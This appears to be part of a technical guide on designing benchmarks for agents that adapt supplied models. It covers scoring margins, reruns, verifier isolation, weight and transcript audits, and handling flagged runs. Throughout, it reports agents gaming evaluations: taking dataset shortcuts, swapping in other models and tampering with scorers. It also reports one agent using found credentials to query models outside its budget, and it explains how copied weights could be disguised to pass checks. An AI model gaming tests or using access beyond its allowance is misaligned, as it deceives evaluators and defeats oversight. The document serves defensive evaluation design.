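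**Scoring the gain.** The designer subtracts the strongest frozen control, c, from every score. Dividing by 1 − c, as *RSIGym* does with the initial system's score, gives the share of the possible improvement. A frozen submission then earns about zero, but the result is noisier because both scores contain errors. With 200 questions for each and a control of 0.72, the standard error of the difference is

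√(2 × 0.72 × 0.28 / 200) ≈ 0.045,

compared with 0.032 for a single score. It is better to give both models the same questions and compare them question by question. If they are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error falls to √(0.10/200), or about 0.022.

Dividing by 1 − c magnifies the noise when the frozen model is strong. With separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the index is about 0.16 for a control of 0.72 and 0.44 for a control of 0.95. Replacing negative gains with zero also biases the score upward, because unlucky results no longer offset lucky ones. Even if the designer knows the control's true accuracy, a frozen model at 0.72 would earn about 0.05 on average in the example, and about 0.13 if it could keep the best of five independent tries. Letting the score go negative, as *RSIGym* does, removes this bias for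 single tries.

**Requiring a minimum gain for each tier.** The thresholds become T_k = c + m_k, where m_k is the gain that tier k requires. The first margin, m_1, should be large enough that a frozen model rarely passes by luck. With a standard error of 0.045 and a margin of 7.4 points, an unadapted submission passes about 5% of the time. If it has five independent tries, the margin must be about 10.4 points to keep its overall chance of passing at about 5%. With 2,000 questions for each score, a margin of 2.3 points is enough for one try.

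In the invented task, the designer could require gains of 8, 14 and 20 points, which puts the tiers at 80%, 86% and 92%. The model at 81% then earns 0.3 and the other two submissions earn nothing. The drawback is that a real improvement of five points also earns nothing, so an agent in training gets no signal that it was making progress. If the frozen control had scored 90%, the top tier would require an impossible 110%. The designer should therefore check that the reference solution clears at least the first tier before fixing the margins. If the top tier is above the reference solution's score, the designer needs other evidence that a submission can reach it.

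**Multiplying by a gate.** A gate G is 1 if a submission meets a condition and 0 if it does not, and the designer multiplies the reward by it. In a chip-design task in *Environments for Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, for instance, an illegal design scores nothing. Dong and colleagues combine a gate with a graded score:

s(x) = G(x) · min(3, max(0, log(J(x)/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base))).

J is a positive quantity such as a speedup, J_base is its value for the baseline, and J_ref is its value for a strong reference. If the baseline is 1 and the reference is a fourfold speedup, an eightfold speedup scores log 8/log 4, or 1.5. The logarithm follows from requiring that the unit of measurement not matter and that successive improvements add up. For metrics without a natural zero, Dong and colleagues use a linear score with the same limits.

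Some adaptation tasks need a gate. In AI4AI-Bench's pruning task, agents remove weights from a language model and the benchmark measures its perplexity. Removing weights usually makes a model worse, so the unpruned model would probably score very well on perplexity alone. The verifier therefore has to check separately that the agent removed the required weights.

The drawback of a gate is that a mistake in it takes away the whole reward, even when the work was good. A gate that checks only whether some weight has changed is too weak, because a negligible training step like the one in Meng and colleagues' sixth attempt passes it. Multiplying the score by a ratio is less drastic than a yes-or-no gate. In the unlearning competition, the method with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the weights, and the accuracy ratios lowered its final score more than any other method's.

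Replacing tiers with a continuous score keeps information that tiers discard. Dong and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench test that times a database query, compares the time with a threshold and then discards it. They reran 13 tasks with four models and kept such measurements. On one task, three models passed every time, but one of them had a median speedup of 10.9, while the other two reached only 1.3, about the same as the reference solution. The measurements also helped expose two runs that had passed by reward hacking.

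Graded scores do not always separate models better than pass-or-fail grades. On MLE-bench, pass-or-fail grades divided the ten best agents into four groups, while the graded score divided them into only three, because a few extreme values dominate some Kaggle metrics. The averaging method also matters. Failed tasks dominate the continuous official score of SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code speedups, and that score could not separate seven models that pass-or-fail grading divided into four groups. The reference must also be well above the baseline. Without a limit on each task's score, one SWE-fficiency task with an expert speedup of 1.001 would have made up a third of the total score.

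With a finer score, people are also more likely to read meaning into small differences. On SWE-bench Verified, agents next to each other in the ranking are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's accepted repairs, so more decimal places would not make the ranking reliable. A continuous score also does not prevent an unadapted model from ranking first if it scores highest.

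For most adaptation tasks, the safest rule is to put zero at the strongest frozen control, pay nothing until the gain exceeds a margin set from the noise, and make the reward continuous above it:

R = G · (s − c)/(u − c) if s − c ≥ m, and 0 otherwise,

where m is the margin and u is a perfect score or a well-supported upper limit. With m at 8 points and u at 100%, the three invented submissions earn 0, 0 and 0.32. The jump at the margin still rewards some luck, but a submission just above it earns 0.29 rather than the maximum. Publishing the raw scores next to the rewards lets readers see the gains that fell short of the margin, and the losses.

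A reward rule cannot create room for improvement. Meng and colleagues' untouched model scored 67 points below the maximum, but no attempt raised that score by even one point.

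## Restricting what may be submitted and rerunning it

A reward rule applies to the score, regardless of which model or program produced it. Designers can also restrict what candidates submit. Tighter restrictions leave fewer ways to score without adapting the supplied model, but they exclude some good solutions and may require the organiser to do the training.

### Predictions, weights, data or code

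| What the candidate submits | How it can score without adapting the supplied model | What the organiser does |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for the test questions | Use the frozen model, another model, a fixed rule or answers the agent already knows | Scores a file |
| Model weights | Submit the frozen weights or somebody else's | Runs the model on the test questions |
| Training data and settings | Choose training that changes almost nothing | Trains the supplied model, then tests it |
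| Source code for training | Write code that trains nothing or loads other weights | Runs unfamiliar code, perhaps for hours, then tests the result |

Predictions leave the most room for shortcuts. In MLE-bench, the set of Kaggle competitions described earlier, an agent submits only a table of predictions. A language model may remember the labels of a public dataset, so Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues require in *MLE-bench* (2024) that a separate model produce the predictions. The table doesn't show whether one did, so they provide a tool that uses GPT-4o to search the agent's logs for handwritten predictions and calls to outside language models. They also compare the agent's code with 50 leading public solutions and disqualify it if its similarity to any of them exceeds 60%. A designer who wants to use these checks has to collect the agent's logs and code as well as its predictions.

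If candidates submit weights, the organiser controls the prompt and the surrounding code, so candidates can't replace the model with a fixed program. They can still substitute another model, as Kimi K2.5 did in PostTrainBench. A size limit helps prevent this if the available public models are much larger. OpenAI's *Model Craft Parameter Golf Challenge Terms and Conditions* limit the weights and training code together to 16 megabytes, and training to ten minutes on eight H100 processors. Such a short time limit makes it practical for an organiser to rerun the code. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, and rerunning 2,000 of them once would take at most about 2,700 processor-hours. OpenAI also found that coding agents made it harder to review submissions and attribute the work.

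If candidates submit only data and settings, as in the benchmark by Meng and colleagues, the organiser trains the supplied model with trusted code, so candidates cannot substitute another model. Letting candidates submit source code gives them more freedom, but the organiser then has to run programs that somebody else wrote.

Competitions restricted and reran submissions before AI agents took part in them. In MineRL, teams built programs that learned to complete a long task in the video game Minecraft. According to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 13 teams reached the final round, and each could submit up to five learning procedures. The organisers reran these procedures from random weights, with altered actions and new textures. MineRL had no supplied model to adapt, but the rerun was also meant to ensure that the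 score came from learning under the organisers' supervision.

A rerun alone does not ensure that a submission learns, because its code may follow fixed rules. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) describes a scheme that the organisers added for the 2020 competition. It turns actions and observations into lists of numbers with no readable meaning, which makes it hard to write a rule such as "if you have wood, make planks". *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) reports that the organisers also read the teams' code and disqualified those that broke the rules. To save compute, they accepted trained agents in the first round and retrained only the finalists' submissions, on one processor for four days.

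### Four hours to edit, twelve hours to run

AI4AI-Bench applies the same idea to supplied models. Chi and colleagues give an agent four hours on one B300 processor to improve the training algorithm in a research repository. The agent can edit the code, train models and check a quick proxy metric any number of times. It then submits only the edited source code, without weights, saved results or notes.

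The organisers apply the edits in a fresh container and run the code from the beginning for up to twelve hours. They score the last three saved models with an evaluator that they fixed before the first run and that the agent never sees, and they count the best score. Two of the ten repositories average or prune existing models instead of training one, so the organisers run their code once.

An agent therefore can't submit a model it downloaded or trained during the four hours. It can't submit a fixed rule either, because the evaluator accepts only a loadable model. The submitted code could still fetch other weights during the rerun. The instructions for the RAGEN task forbid this, along with outside training examples and lookups written for the evaluation. A designer can enforce much of the ban by blocking the network during the rerun and limiting the size of the submitted code, since weights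 can also be hidden in a source file.

The agent may still have seen some of the test data. In the reward-modelling task, where a model learns to judge which of two answers is better, 512 of the 2,985 test pairs are visible during the four hours. The repository's own algorithm gets 74.9% right. If the score is a plain average, a model that memorized the visible pairs and matched that algorithm on the rest would get about 79.2%, more than the best submission's 77.1%. Chi and colleagues invalidate a run if any training example overlaps with the test benchmark. Leaving the visible pairs out of the final score would be safer.

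Honest work can also fail when it is rerun in a fresh container. *BenchMeUp* (2026) describes a system in which agents build software-engineering tasks. In 108 of the 198 tasks, a stage that had worked in the agent's container failed in a new one, usually because it relied on something the agent had installed or left behind. Failures were rarer in AI4AI-Bench, where the repositories are ready to run. Of 290 attempts, 11 ended with complete code whose long run produced no valid model, and another eight ended without usable code. Designers should let candidates test their work in a fresh container before submitting it, so that a missing file isn't mistaken for a failed idea.

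The larger drawback is the compute required. Rerunning the eight tasks that involve training could take up to 2,784 processor-hours for the 29 agent configurations, compared with 1,160 for the agents' own work on all ten tasks.

Even after a rerun, a score needs to be compared with the untrained model's, which the RAGEN instructions give. The task is to make a language model better at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The supplied model solves 60 of the 512 test boards (11.7%) without training. The repository's algorithm raises this to 87 (17.0%), which scores 0.1 on the benchmark's scale. Code that saved the starting model unchanged would score about 0.07. Of the 23 submissions that produced a score, four solved fewer boards than the untrained model. The rerun confirms that these four results came from the supplied model, but the agents' training had made it worse.

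### What the agents had changed

Chi and colleagues also had a language model read 280 submissions and sort the agents' code changes into two groups. Changes to the run affect its length, settings such as the learning rate, which saved model is kept, or how many weights are trained. Changes to the learning procedure affect the quantity that training minimizes, the signal the model learns from, the rule for updating its weights, or the data.

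| What the submission changed | Submissions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run | 141 | 0.126 |
| The learning procedure, usually together with the run | 122 | 0.226 |
| Nothing that could be classified | 17 | not reported |

More than half of the 263 submissions that changed anything left the learning procedure as it was, yet they averaged slightly more than the original code's score of 0.1. All of them had passed the same clean rerun. The rerun shows that a model came from the supplied starting point and the submitted code, but not that the agent improved how the model learns.

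Longer training alone could explain some gains. On RAGEN, the original algorithm finishes training in about 46 minutes, but a submission may run for twelve hours, and agents are told to use that time. Of the 263 submissions, 253 changed how long training lasts or how often it saves a model. A better control for the learning method would be the original algorithm with its step limit raised to fill the twelve hours. If a submission only matched that control, its advantage would come from the extra time.

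The difference between 0.226 and 0.126 is about 4.5 standard errors, and it doesn't depend on one task. Without the RAGEN task, where several agents reached a perfect score, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. But Chi and colleagues point out that the comparison was not randomized, and stronger agents changed the learning procedure more often, so some of the difference may reflect the agents' general ability. The labels also depend on one language model's reading of the code.

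Rerunning a submission doesn't guarantee that its model will do well on other tasks. In a 2023 competition, teams had 24 hours on one graphics processor to fine-tune a language model. According to *Birbal* (2024), a paper about one of the entries, the organisers accepted only base models without instruction tuning and reproduced the training themselves before the final ranking. In *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025), Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues compared results on public and unseen tasks and found that the top models had significantly overfitted to the public benchmarks.

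### Why a written rule is not enough

Telling agents which shortcuts to avoid would take much less work. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on three prediction tasks built from artificial tables. Each task had a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but failed on a hidden one. Agents could complete the tasks without the shortcuts.

One task works like predicting how much customers will spend when the same customers appear in the training and test data. The target for a row with features x from customer e is

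y = βᵀx + b_e + noise.

An agent can learn βᵀx from the features and apply it to any customer. The offset b_e is specific to one customer and can't be predicted from the features. Each customer in the public test set also has four rows in the training data, so averaging those rows' targets recovers most of the offset. About 40% of the target's variance comes from the features, 40% from the offsets and 20% from noise, so this shortcut cuts the typical error from about 0.77 to 0.50 standard deviations. It gives no advantage on the hidden test set, where all the customers are new.

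The second task's training data contains hidden near-copies of the test rows. In the third task, the labels are random, so an honest agent should report that there is nothing to learn.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on all three tasks, with and without a validity rule in the instructions. Under the rule, a gain doesn't count if it appears to depend on leakage, duplicates or overlap between customers, and the agent must discard such work and report the problem. Two language-model judges then decided whether each final solution had taken a shortcut. The table gives the percentage of solutions judged to have taken one.

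| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All agents | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The overall rate was 57.1%. The rule lowered it by about six points, mostly because of GPT-5.4. Kimi's rates are low partly because about half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did record experiments, 46.8% took the shortcut.

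The figures from runs without the rule are open to dispute. The instructions were to get the best public score without using the test labels. They did not ban averages of the training labels, which many human competitors would also have used. A method that looks for similar rows could also benefit from the near-copies without the agent noticing them. The 54.0% is stronger evidence because the rule named these shortcuts.

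The rule changed how the agents described their solutions more than it changed the solutions themselves. Prasad and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs that took the shortcut both with and without the rule. The agent openly questioned the method's validity in 9.7% of these runs without the rule and 26.5% with it, but submitted the solution anyway.

Written rules are still worth having. In a small preliminary trial, Prasad and colleagues removed PostTrainBench's four rules against specific kinds of cheating. Agents then cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four under the original rules, though the runs differed in length and in the model being trained. In another trial, asking agents to log their experiments seemed to stop the cheating, which occurred in none of three runs with the request and two of three without it. On BAITBENCH, asking agents to judge the validity of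 each logged experiment made no difference.

BAITBENCH's percentages show that a designer can't assume agents will obey a rule when the score rewards breaking it. They don't predict how often agents will swap a supplied model, because BAITBENCH doesn't supply one. In BAITBENCH, scoring on the hidden test set would remove the reward for breaking the rule. The equivalent in model adaptation is to accept only submissions that can't contain another model.

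### Keeping the verifier separate

If the organiser runs submitted code, that code must not be able to reach the scoring program or the answers. Without this isolation the score may be false, though isolation doesn't show that a model adapted. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two protections separately and together, using small language models. A protected copy of the evaluator stopped agents from changing the scoring but left the test data readable during training. Blocking access to the test data stopped agents from reading it but left the scoring open to change. Scripted attacks succeeded in every run with either protection alone and in none with both.

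When ordinary agents ran without a protected evaluator, they altered the scoring in half of the runs. Protecting the evaluator stopped this, but typical running time rose by 25–31%. The tampering rate was exactly half for each of the two language models. Each model ran equally often with two agent designs, so one design may account for all the tampering.

Breakwater, the hardened evaluation system that Zhou and colleagues built for Singularity-Bench, checks that the installed programs are the same before and after the agent's work, blocks unauthorized calls to outside models, and stops everything the agent left running. It then runs the submitted code with restricted privileges in a stage separate from the final scoring. It also records the agent's activity in a log that the agent cannot read or change. For a model-adaptation task, this log may be the most useful feature, because a judge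 needs a reliable account of the training to notice that hardly any took place.

Breakwater caught every attack that Zhou and colleagues tried. The same team chose the attacks and built the defence, so the result is weaker evidence that Breakwater would catch untested attacks. Breakwater also would not lower the score of a frozen model that a candidate submitted openly and within the rules.

### How much of the method to prescribe

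Every restriction risks excluding a better solution that the designer didn't foresee. Zhou and colleagues argue that narrow tasks can reduce AI development to adjusting the settings of an existing system and keep strong agents from finding larger improvements elsewhere. In AI4AI-Bench's pruning task, for example, the original code prunes in a single pass without training, and the resulting model has a perplexity of 53.4. One agent added two rounds of training after the pruning, which lowered the perplexity to about 13. A rule against training would have rejected this submission, even though its model was much better and had the required sparsity.

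MLS-Bench, a set of tasks about improving one component of a machine-learning system, is far stricter. According to its instructions, which *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reproduces, any submission that edits code outside a permitted range of lines scores 0, even if the edit repairs a real fault.

A benchmark needs a narrower task to support a narrower claim. The perfect RAGEN scores from imitation support the claim that an agent can train the model to solve Sokoban boards, but they are no evidence that the agent can improve reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues accept this in practice, since their own reinforcement-learning task prohibits imitation.

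Letting agents change more doesn't guarantee ambitious work either. Chi and colleagues let agents rewrite the whole training procedure, but 141 of the 263 submissions with identifiable changes altered only the run settings. Restrictive rules therefore can't be the only reason agents stick to adjusting settings.

Designers should write down the claim they want scores to support before they write the rules, and then prohibit only what would make that claim false. For adaptation in the narrow sense, that means fixing the starting model, controlling the rerun and withholding the test data, while allowing any training method. If they also want to make a claim about one method, they can publish a separate ranking for submissions that used only that method. A perfect Sokoban score from imitation would then appear in the open ranking but not in the one for reinforcement learning.

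## Checking whether a high-scoring submission changed the model

An organiser who trains the supplied model with trusted code, or reruns a submission from the beginning, knows which model produced the result. Many organisers lack the resources for this and accept finished weights, sometimes with a wrapper, so they have to examine high-scoring submissions afterwards. The easiest check takes seconds, and the most demanding requires new test questions.

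| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File hash and architecture | An exact copy of a known model, or a model of the wrong design | The same weights in another file format, or a different model of the right design |
| Size of the weight change | Training that left the model almost as it was | Changes that came from random noise or from somebody else's training |
| Similarity to public models | A disguised copy | A copy of a model that nobody published |
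| Training logs and saved checkpoints | A break in the path from the supplied model to the submitted one | Forged logs |
| Review of the agent's transcript | Downloads, copied results and stated intentions | One command among hundreds, or work outside the transcript |
| Fresh held-out data | Memorized answers and patterns peculiar to the old test | A strong model that the candidate never trained |

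### Comparing the weights

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, but a different hash means very little. Saving 16-bit weights in a 32-bit format changes the file and its hash without changing the value of a single weight. The next step is therefore to load both models and compare the values layer by layer:

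δ = ‖W − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖

Here W₀ is a layer of the supplied model, W is the same layer of the submitted model, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An untouched layer has a δ of 0. The reference solution's δ shows roughly how much real training changes the weights on this task.

A LoRA submission needs an extra step because it contains only an adapter. *ReplayAudit* (2026) writes the merged weights as W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where W₀ is the original weights, A and B are the two small matrices that training changes, r is their rank and α is a scaling factor. LoRA training usually starts with B at zero, so an untrained adapter can be a complete file of the right size and still leave the model unchanged.

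A large δ doesn't prove that training took place, since adding random noise to the weights can produce a δ of any size. An agent can also copy the change from another model. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* describes a legitimate use of this idea, in which developers add the difference between a base model and its post-trained version to the weights of a newer base model, with no additional training. An agent could instead add to the supplied model 90% of the difference between it and its official instruction-tuned version. The result would have a new hash and a sizable δ, and it would not exactly match any public model.

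Comparing the direction of the changes can expose a submission made by moving the supplied model part of the way toward a public one. Let D be the submission's change from the supplied model and P the public model's change from it, each written as one long list of numbers. Their cosine similarity, D·P / (‖D‖‖P‖), is 1 for any scaled copy of the public change, whether the candidate added 90% of it or 10%. The designer can compute the same similarity for the reference solution to learn how similar independent training runs usually are.

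Candidates can also disguise a copy by reordering the model's internal units, which changes most of the weights but not the answers. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, developed a fingerprint that aligns weight matrices to undo such manipulations, then compares them. They report that it correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, and that it runs in under 30 seconds on one graphics processor. The related pairs had gone through heavy changes, including further pretraining, reinforcement learning and pruning.

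That fingerprint test determines whether one model derives from another, so it detects a substitute from a different family. This is not quite enough for most adaptation tasks. If the supplied model is Qwen3-1.7B-Base, both an honest submission and the official Qwen3-1.7B derive from it, so both would pass. To detect the official version, the organiser has to compare the submission with that version directly.

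A negative result is informative only if the tool works on the file being checked. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), which concerns a different kind of model audit, accepts a clean verdict only if the tool also finds planted faults in the same loaded model. Without that control, the paper would have reported clean verdicts on three models that had not loaded properly. An organiser can run a similar control by adding a disguised copy of a public model to the submissions and checking that the comparison finds it.

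### Records of the training

A model's weights alone are rarely enough to determine how it was produced, though they hold some information about it. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes a method that detects harmful fine-tuning by comparing a model's weight change with the changes produced by known kinds of training. The method needs a trusted copy of the starting model, which the organiser of an adaptation task always has. But it was designed to distinguish harmful training from harmless training, and nothing in the result suggests it could detect whether training was useful.

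Training logs are more direct evidence of whether the model changed. In proof-of-learning, a scheme that *SciCheck* (2026) summarizes, the trainer saves intermediate checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier then repeats part of the training and compares the result with the saved checkpoint. Later work showed that an adversary can construct logs that pass this test with less computation than honest training requires.

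The verifier needs more than the saved weights, because each training step also depends on the state of the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into weight updates), the learning-rate schedule and the random number generator. *ReplayAudit* saves all of these in sealed checkpoints. To audit a step, the verifier restores the nearest earlier checkpoint and replays training from there through that step.

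Replaying a random sample of intervals between checkpoints will probably miss a single substitution. If a log has 100 intervals and the candidate replaced the model with another in one of them, an auditor who replays 20 at random has a 20% chance of choosing that one. It would be better to start with the intervals in which the weights changed most, because replacing the model usually causes a large change.

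*OVIG* (2026) covers companies that pay someone else to train a model. The owner publishes the starting checkpoint, data and training procedure beforehand, so the auditors know exactly what to replay. This approach doesn't transfer well to research tasks, where finding a good procedure is the agent's job. As *SciCheck* notes, a system for tracking such work can't require a fixed training procedure at the start. The organiser can still record the procedure as the agent carries it out.

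*RSIGym* does this by running all training on its own service. The agent sends data and settings, and the service returns an identifier for the resulting checkpoint. At the end, the agent submits that identifier and its wrapper. The service keeps the data and the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) for every run, independently of what the agent reports, so a forged log could be checked against those records.

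After each run, *RSIGym* applies three audits. The first searches the training data for sequences of 13 consecutive words or word pieces that also appear in the test tasks, so it would miss a paraphrase. The second checks where the submitted checkpoint came from. The third uses a language model to read the transcript and the submission. All submissions passed the audits.

The researchers stopped one run before it reached this check and excluded it. A separate agent that monitors each run as it happens noticed that Claude Opus 5 had found the credentials for its own model in its container. Claude Opus 5 used them to send requests to about 14 models outside its budget, and 15 requests succeeded, at a cost of about six cents. Training data from those models would not have appeared in the service's record of permitted requests, so checking the checkpoint's origin would not have revealed the problem.

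### Reading the transcript

A transcript can show what the files don't, such as a download followed by a copy into the submission folder, but the decisive command may be a single line in a long record. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a test built from 169 research-agent transcripts, all of which contain reward hacking. The hacks include swapping the required model for an easier one and submitting recycled results. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, of which one is a hack. Someone who read a random tenth of the commands would usually miss it.

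Li and colleagues gave eight language models the full transcripts and asked them to identify the hacked commands by number. Claude Opus 5 did best. On average it found 73% of the hacked commands in a transcript, and 70% of the commands it named were hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69%, but only 55% of the commands it named were hacks. The weakest model, GLM-5.2, found 33%.

These figures measure how often a monitor finds the exact command. That is harder than deciding whether a run broke the rules, which is all that a judge like Rank and colleagues' has to do. On the other hand, a language model inserted 128 of the hacks into real transcripts. The other 41 occurred naturally, but people only confirmed hacks that a language model had already flagged, so the natural cases that are hardest to detect are probably missing. HackBench also has no honest transcripts, so it can't be used to measure how often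 a monitor would wrongly flag an honest candidate.

Fresh test questions take the most work of any check because somebody has to write and verify them, but they are the best protection against a gain that exists only on the old questions. In *RSIGym*, agents can evaluate their work on the same tasks that determine the final score, so the scores are not held out. In one case study, Qwen3.8-27B trained a copy of itself and compared versions on just six tasks, where the chosen version scored 0.75 and the original 0.58. On all 37 tasks the gain disappeared, with the trained version scoring 0.563 and the original 0.567.

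Testing on new questions can't detect a model that was already good, because an official instruction-tuned model will do as well on them as on old ones, and so will the frozen model.

### Why changed weights are not enough

Even if the checks show that the candidate trained the supplied model on permitted data, the training may have contributed nothing to the score or lowered it.

*RSIGym* reports ten small comparisons that varied only the amount of training, with the same wrapper and tasks. The more heavily trained version scored lower in eight of them and solved one more task in each of the other two. In another run, without internet access, Claude Opus 5 trained nine checkpoints and submitted one trained on 690 of the base model's own attempts. That checkpoint succeeded on 21 of 267 attempts, compared with 28 for the system it started from. The submission correctly passed all three audits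 because the agent had followed the rules and changed the weights, even though it had not improved the model.

A large gain can also come with a very small change in the weights. In the track that lets agents change both the model and the wrapper, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the score on the GPQA science questions from 51% to 85% with a checkpoint it had deliberately kept close to the base weights. The agents' wrappers for this benchmark sampled several answers from the model and combined them, so much of the gain may have come from the wrapper. A small δ is not enough to confirm this, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect. The organiser has to measure the contribution of each part.

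### Crossing the weights with the wrapper

The most informative test is to score every combination of the original and submitted weights and wrappers. In a hypothetical example, an agent receives a model that scores 41% in the benchmark's plain wrapper, and submits new weights and a new wrapper that together score 79%.

| | Plain wrapper | Submitted wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 41 | 78 |
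| Submitted weights | 43 | 79 |

The submitted weights add 2 points in the plain wrapper (43 − 41) and 1 point in the submitted wrapper (79 − 78). The submitted wrapper adds 37 points with the original weights (78 − 41) and 36 with the submitted weights (79 − 43). The weights therefore account for 1 to 2 points of the 38-point gain, and the wrapper for 36 to 37. A reader given only the scores of 41 and 79 would see a trained model that had almost doubled its score, and could not tell that nearly all of the gain came from the wrapper.

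The 2-point contribution from the weights may be chance, since its standard error is about 2.2 points with 1,000 test questions and independent scores. The wrapper's 37-point contribution is about 18 times its standard error. All four scores need to come from the same questions and settings, including how many answers the model may generate for each question.

The effects of the new wrapper and the new weights can't always be separated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original system scored 41, the new wrapper alone 42, the new weights alone 40, and both together 79. The new weights then lower the score by 1 point with the old wrapper and raise it by 37 with the new one. This could happen if the agent trained the model to answer in a format that only the new wrapper can read. Since neither part works alone, it would be wrong to credit either with a fixed share of the gain,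 and publishing all four scores avoids having to do so.

Real studies often test only some of the combinations of weights and wrapper. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's software-repair run in *RSIGym* compares the base and trained weights only in the agent's wrapper. On 30 development tasks, the base weights scored 0.344 and the trained weights 0.600, so training added about 26 points in that wrapper. An early checkpoint had produced badly formed commands, and the later model followed the tool interface more reliably. The run lacks a score for the trained weights in the original wrapper, which would show whether the model had also improved without the agent's code.

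If candidates may submit only weights, the second wrapper can be a prompt with worked examples, like the one Rank and colleagues gave their base models.

### Replacing the model with a weaker one

The crossing test shows that the invented wrapper raises the score, but not how. The wrapper might help the model use abilities it already has, or it might contain the answers. To find out which, the organiser puts a much weaker model into the same wrapper. Say this model scores 12% in the plain wrapper.

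If a weak model scores 77% in the submitted wrapper, almost the same as the original model's 78%, the submission doesn't depend on the model. The wrapper may contain a lookup table, a fixed rule, or an undisclosed call to another model. If the weak model instead scores 30%, the wrapper helps, but the result still depends on the model.

The test also catches wrappers that call the supplied model and ignore its answers, which a rule requiring a minimum number of calls would miss. The comparison with the plain wrapper matters because easy questions could produce the same tie without any trick. If the weak model had also scored 77% in the plain wrapper, the questions would explain the tie.

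A low score is harder to interpret. A small model may fail only because it can't produce the format the wrapper expects, even though a fixed rule accounts for most of the score whenever the format is right. The organiser can check this by replacing the model with a program that returns correctly formatted but meaningless answers. If that program scores well, the score comes from the rule.

### An audit of one run in three

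*MMPostTrainBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked six agents to improve Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model that handles text, images, audio and video, on eight target benchmarks. Each agent had three runs per benchmark, each with eight processors and up to 24 hours. The audit looks for contaminated training data, unauthorized access, prohibited use of data splits and misuse of evaluation information. None of these categories covers an untouched or substituted model, so a clean audit does not show whether the agent changed the original model.

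The published audit covers one of the three runs for each pairing, or 48 of 144 runs, and it flagged ten. If those runs were typical, it would have flagged about 20 of the other 96.

Four of the ten flags came from JointAVBench, a set of questions about video with sound. The correct answer is D for 91.58% of its 1,948 test questions, so a model that always answered D would score 91.6%. The highest score in the audit's records is 71.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's model chose D in 66% of cases and Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash's in 73%. When Liu and colleagues weighted each possible answer equally, the two models' accuracy was only 45% and 49%. Both models had changed weights and scored above the base model's 59.9%, but much of the gain may come from a tendency to choose D. A constant-answer control before release would have exposed the imbalance.

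Liu and colleagues reset a flagged run to the base model's score before averaging. For run r with raw score s_r, and a base score b, the adjusted score is

s̃_r = b if the audit flags the run, and s_r otherwise,

and the result is (s̃₁ + s̃₂ + s̃₃)/3. After this adjustment, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average on JointAVBench is still 5.0 points above the base, and Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash's is 4.0 points above. These are the two largest gains in the main results. Since the flagged run in each case now contributes no gain, all of it comes from the two runs outside the published audit. Working backwards from the averages, Gemini's two other runs scored about 67.4% on average. They may have learned the same habit. When an audit finds a fault in one run, the organiser should audit all the runs on that task before publishing an average.

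### What to do with a flagged run

Organisers can reset a flagged run to the base score, give it zero, exclude it, or publish the raw and adjusted results together. This choice can change an average by more than most training does. The averages below are recalculated from the scores that Liu and colleagues report, and one of the three runs in each column is flagged.

| Treatment of the flagged run | Gemini 3.8 Flash, JointAVBench | GPT-5.6-terra, JointAVBench | GPT-5.6-sol, MMMU-Pro |
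|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as submitted | 68.7 | 62.6 | 41.7 |
| Reset to the base score | 64.9 | 60.0 | 41.9 |
| Set to zero | 44.9 | 40.0 | 27.9 |
| Excluded | 67.4 | 60.0 | 41.9 |
| *Base model, for comparison* | *59.9* | *59.9* | *41.9* |

Scoring the run as zero makes the average useless as a measure of the model, because no model in these columns performs nearly that badly. Excluding the run keeps the average meaningful if the remaining runs are clean, but for Gemini it gives more weight to two runs that the published audit didn't cover.

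In the last column, the reset raises the average. GPT-5.6-sol's flagged run had scored 41.38, below the base model's 41.91, so resetting it to the base score improved its result. The same happened to its flagged run on a video benchmark. The organiser can prevent this by giving each flagged run the lower of its raw score and the base score.

Candidates who know the rules will take them into account. *Leaderboard Incentives* models this as a game in which the benchmark's designer first chooses how to evaluate, and competing developers then decide how much to spend on raising their scores on that benchmark. To compare sanctions, it is enough to extend the break-even calculation for PostTrainBench's reset. Let x be the score from an undetected shortcut, h the score from honest work and v the score of a run that is caught. Honest work has the higher expected score if the chance of detection exceeds

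(x − h) / (x − v).

In an invented example, the base model scores 41, an honest submission scores 60 and a shortcut scores 79. If flagged submissions are reset to the base score, v is 41, and the organiser has to catch more than 50% of shortcuts to bring their average score below 60. If flagged submissions score zero, catching about 24% is enough. But if the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, an honest candidate loses about 1 point on average under the reset and 3 points under the zero rule.

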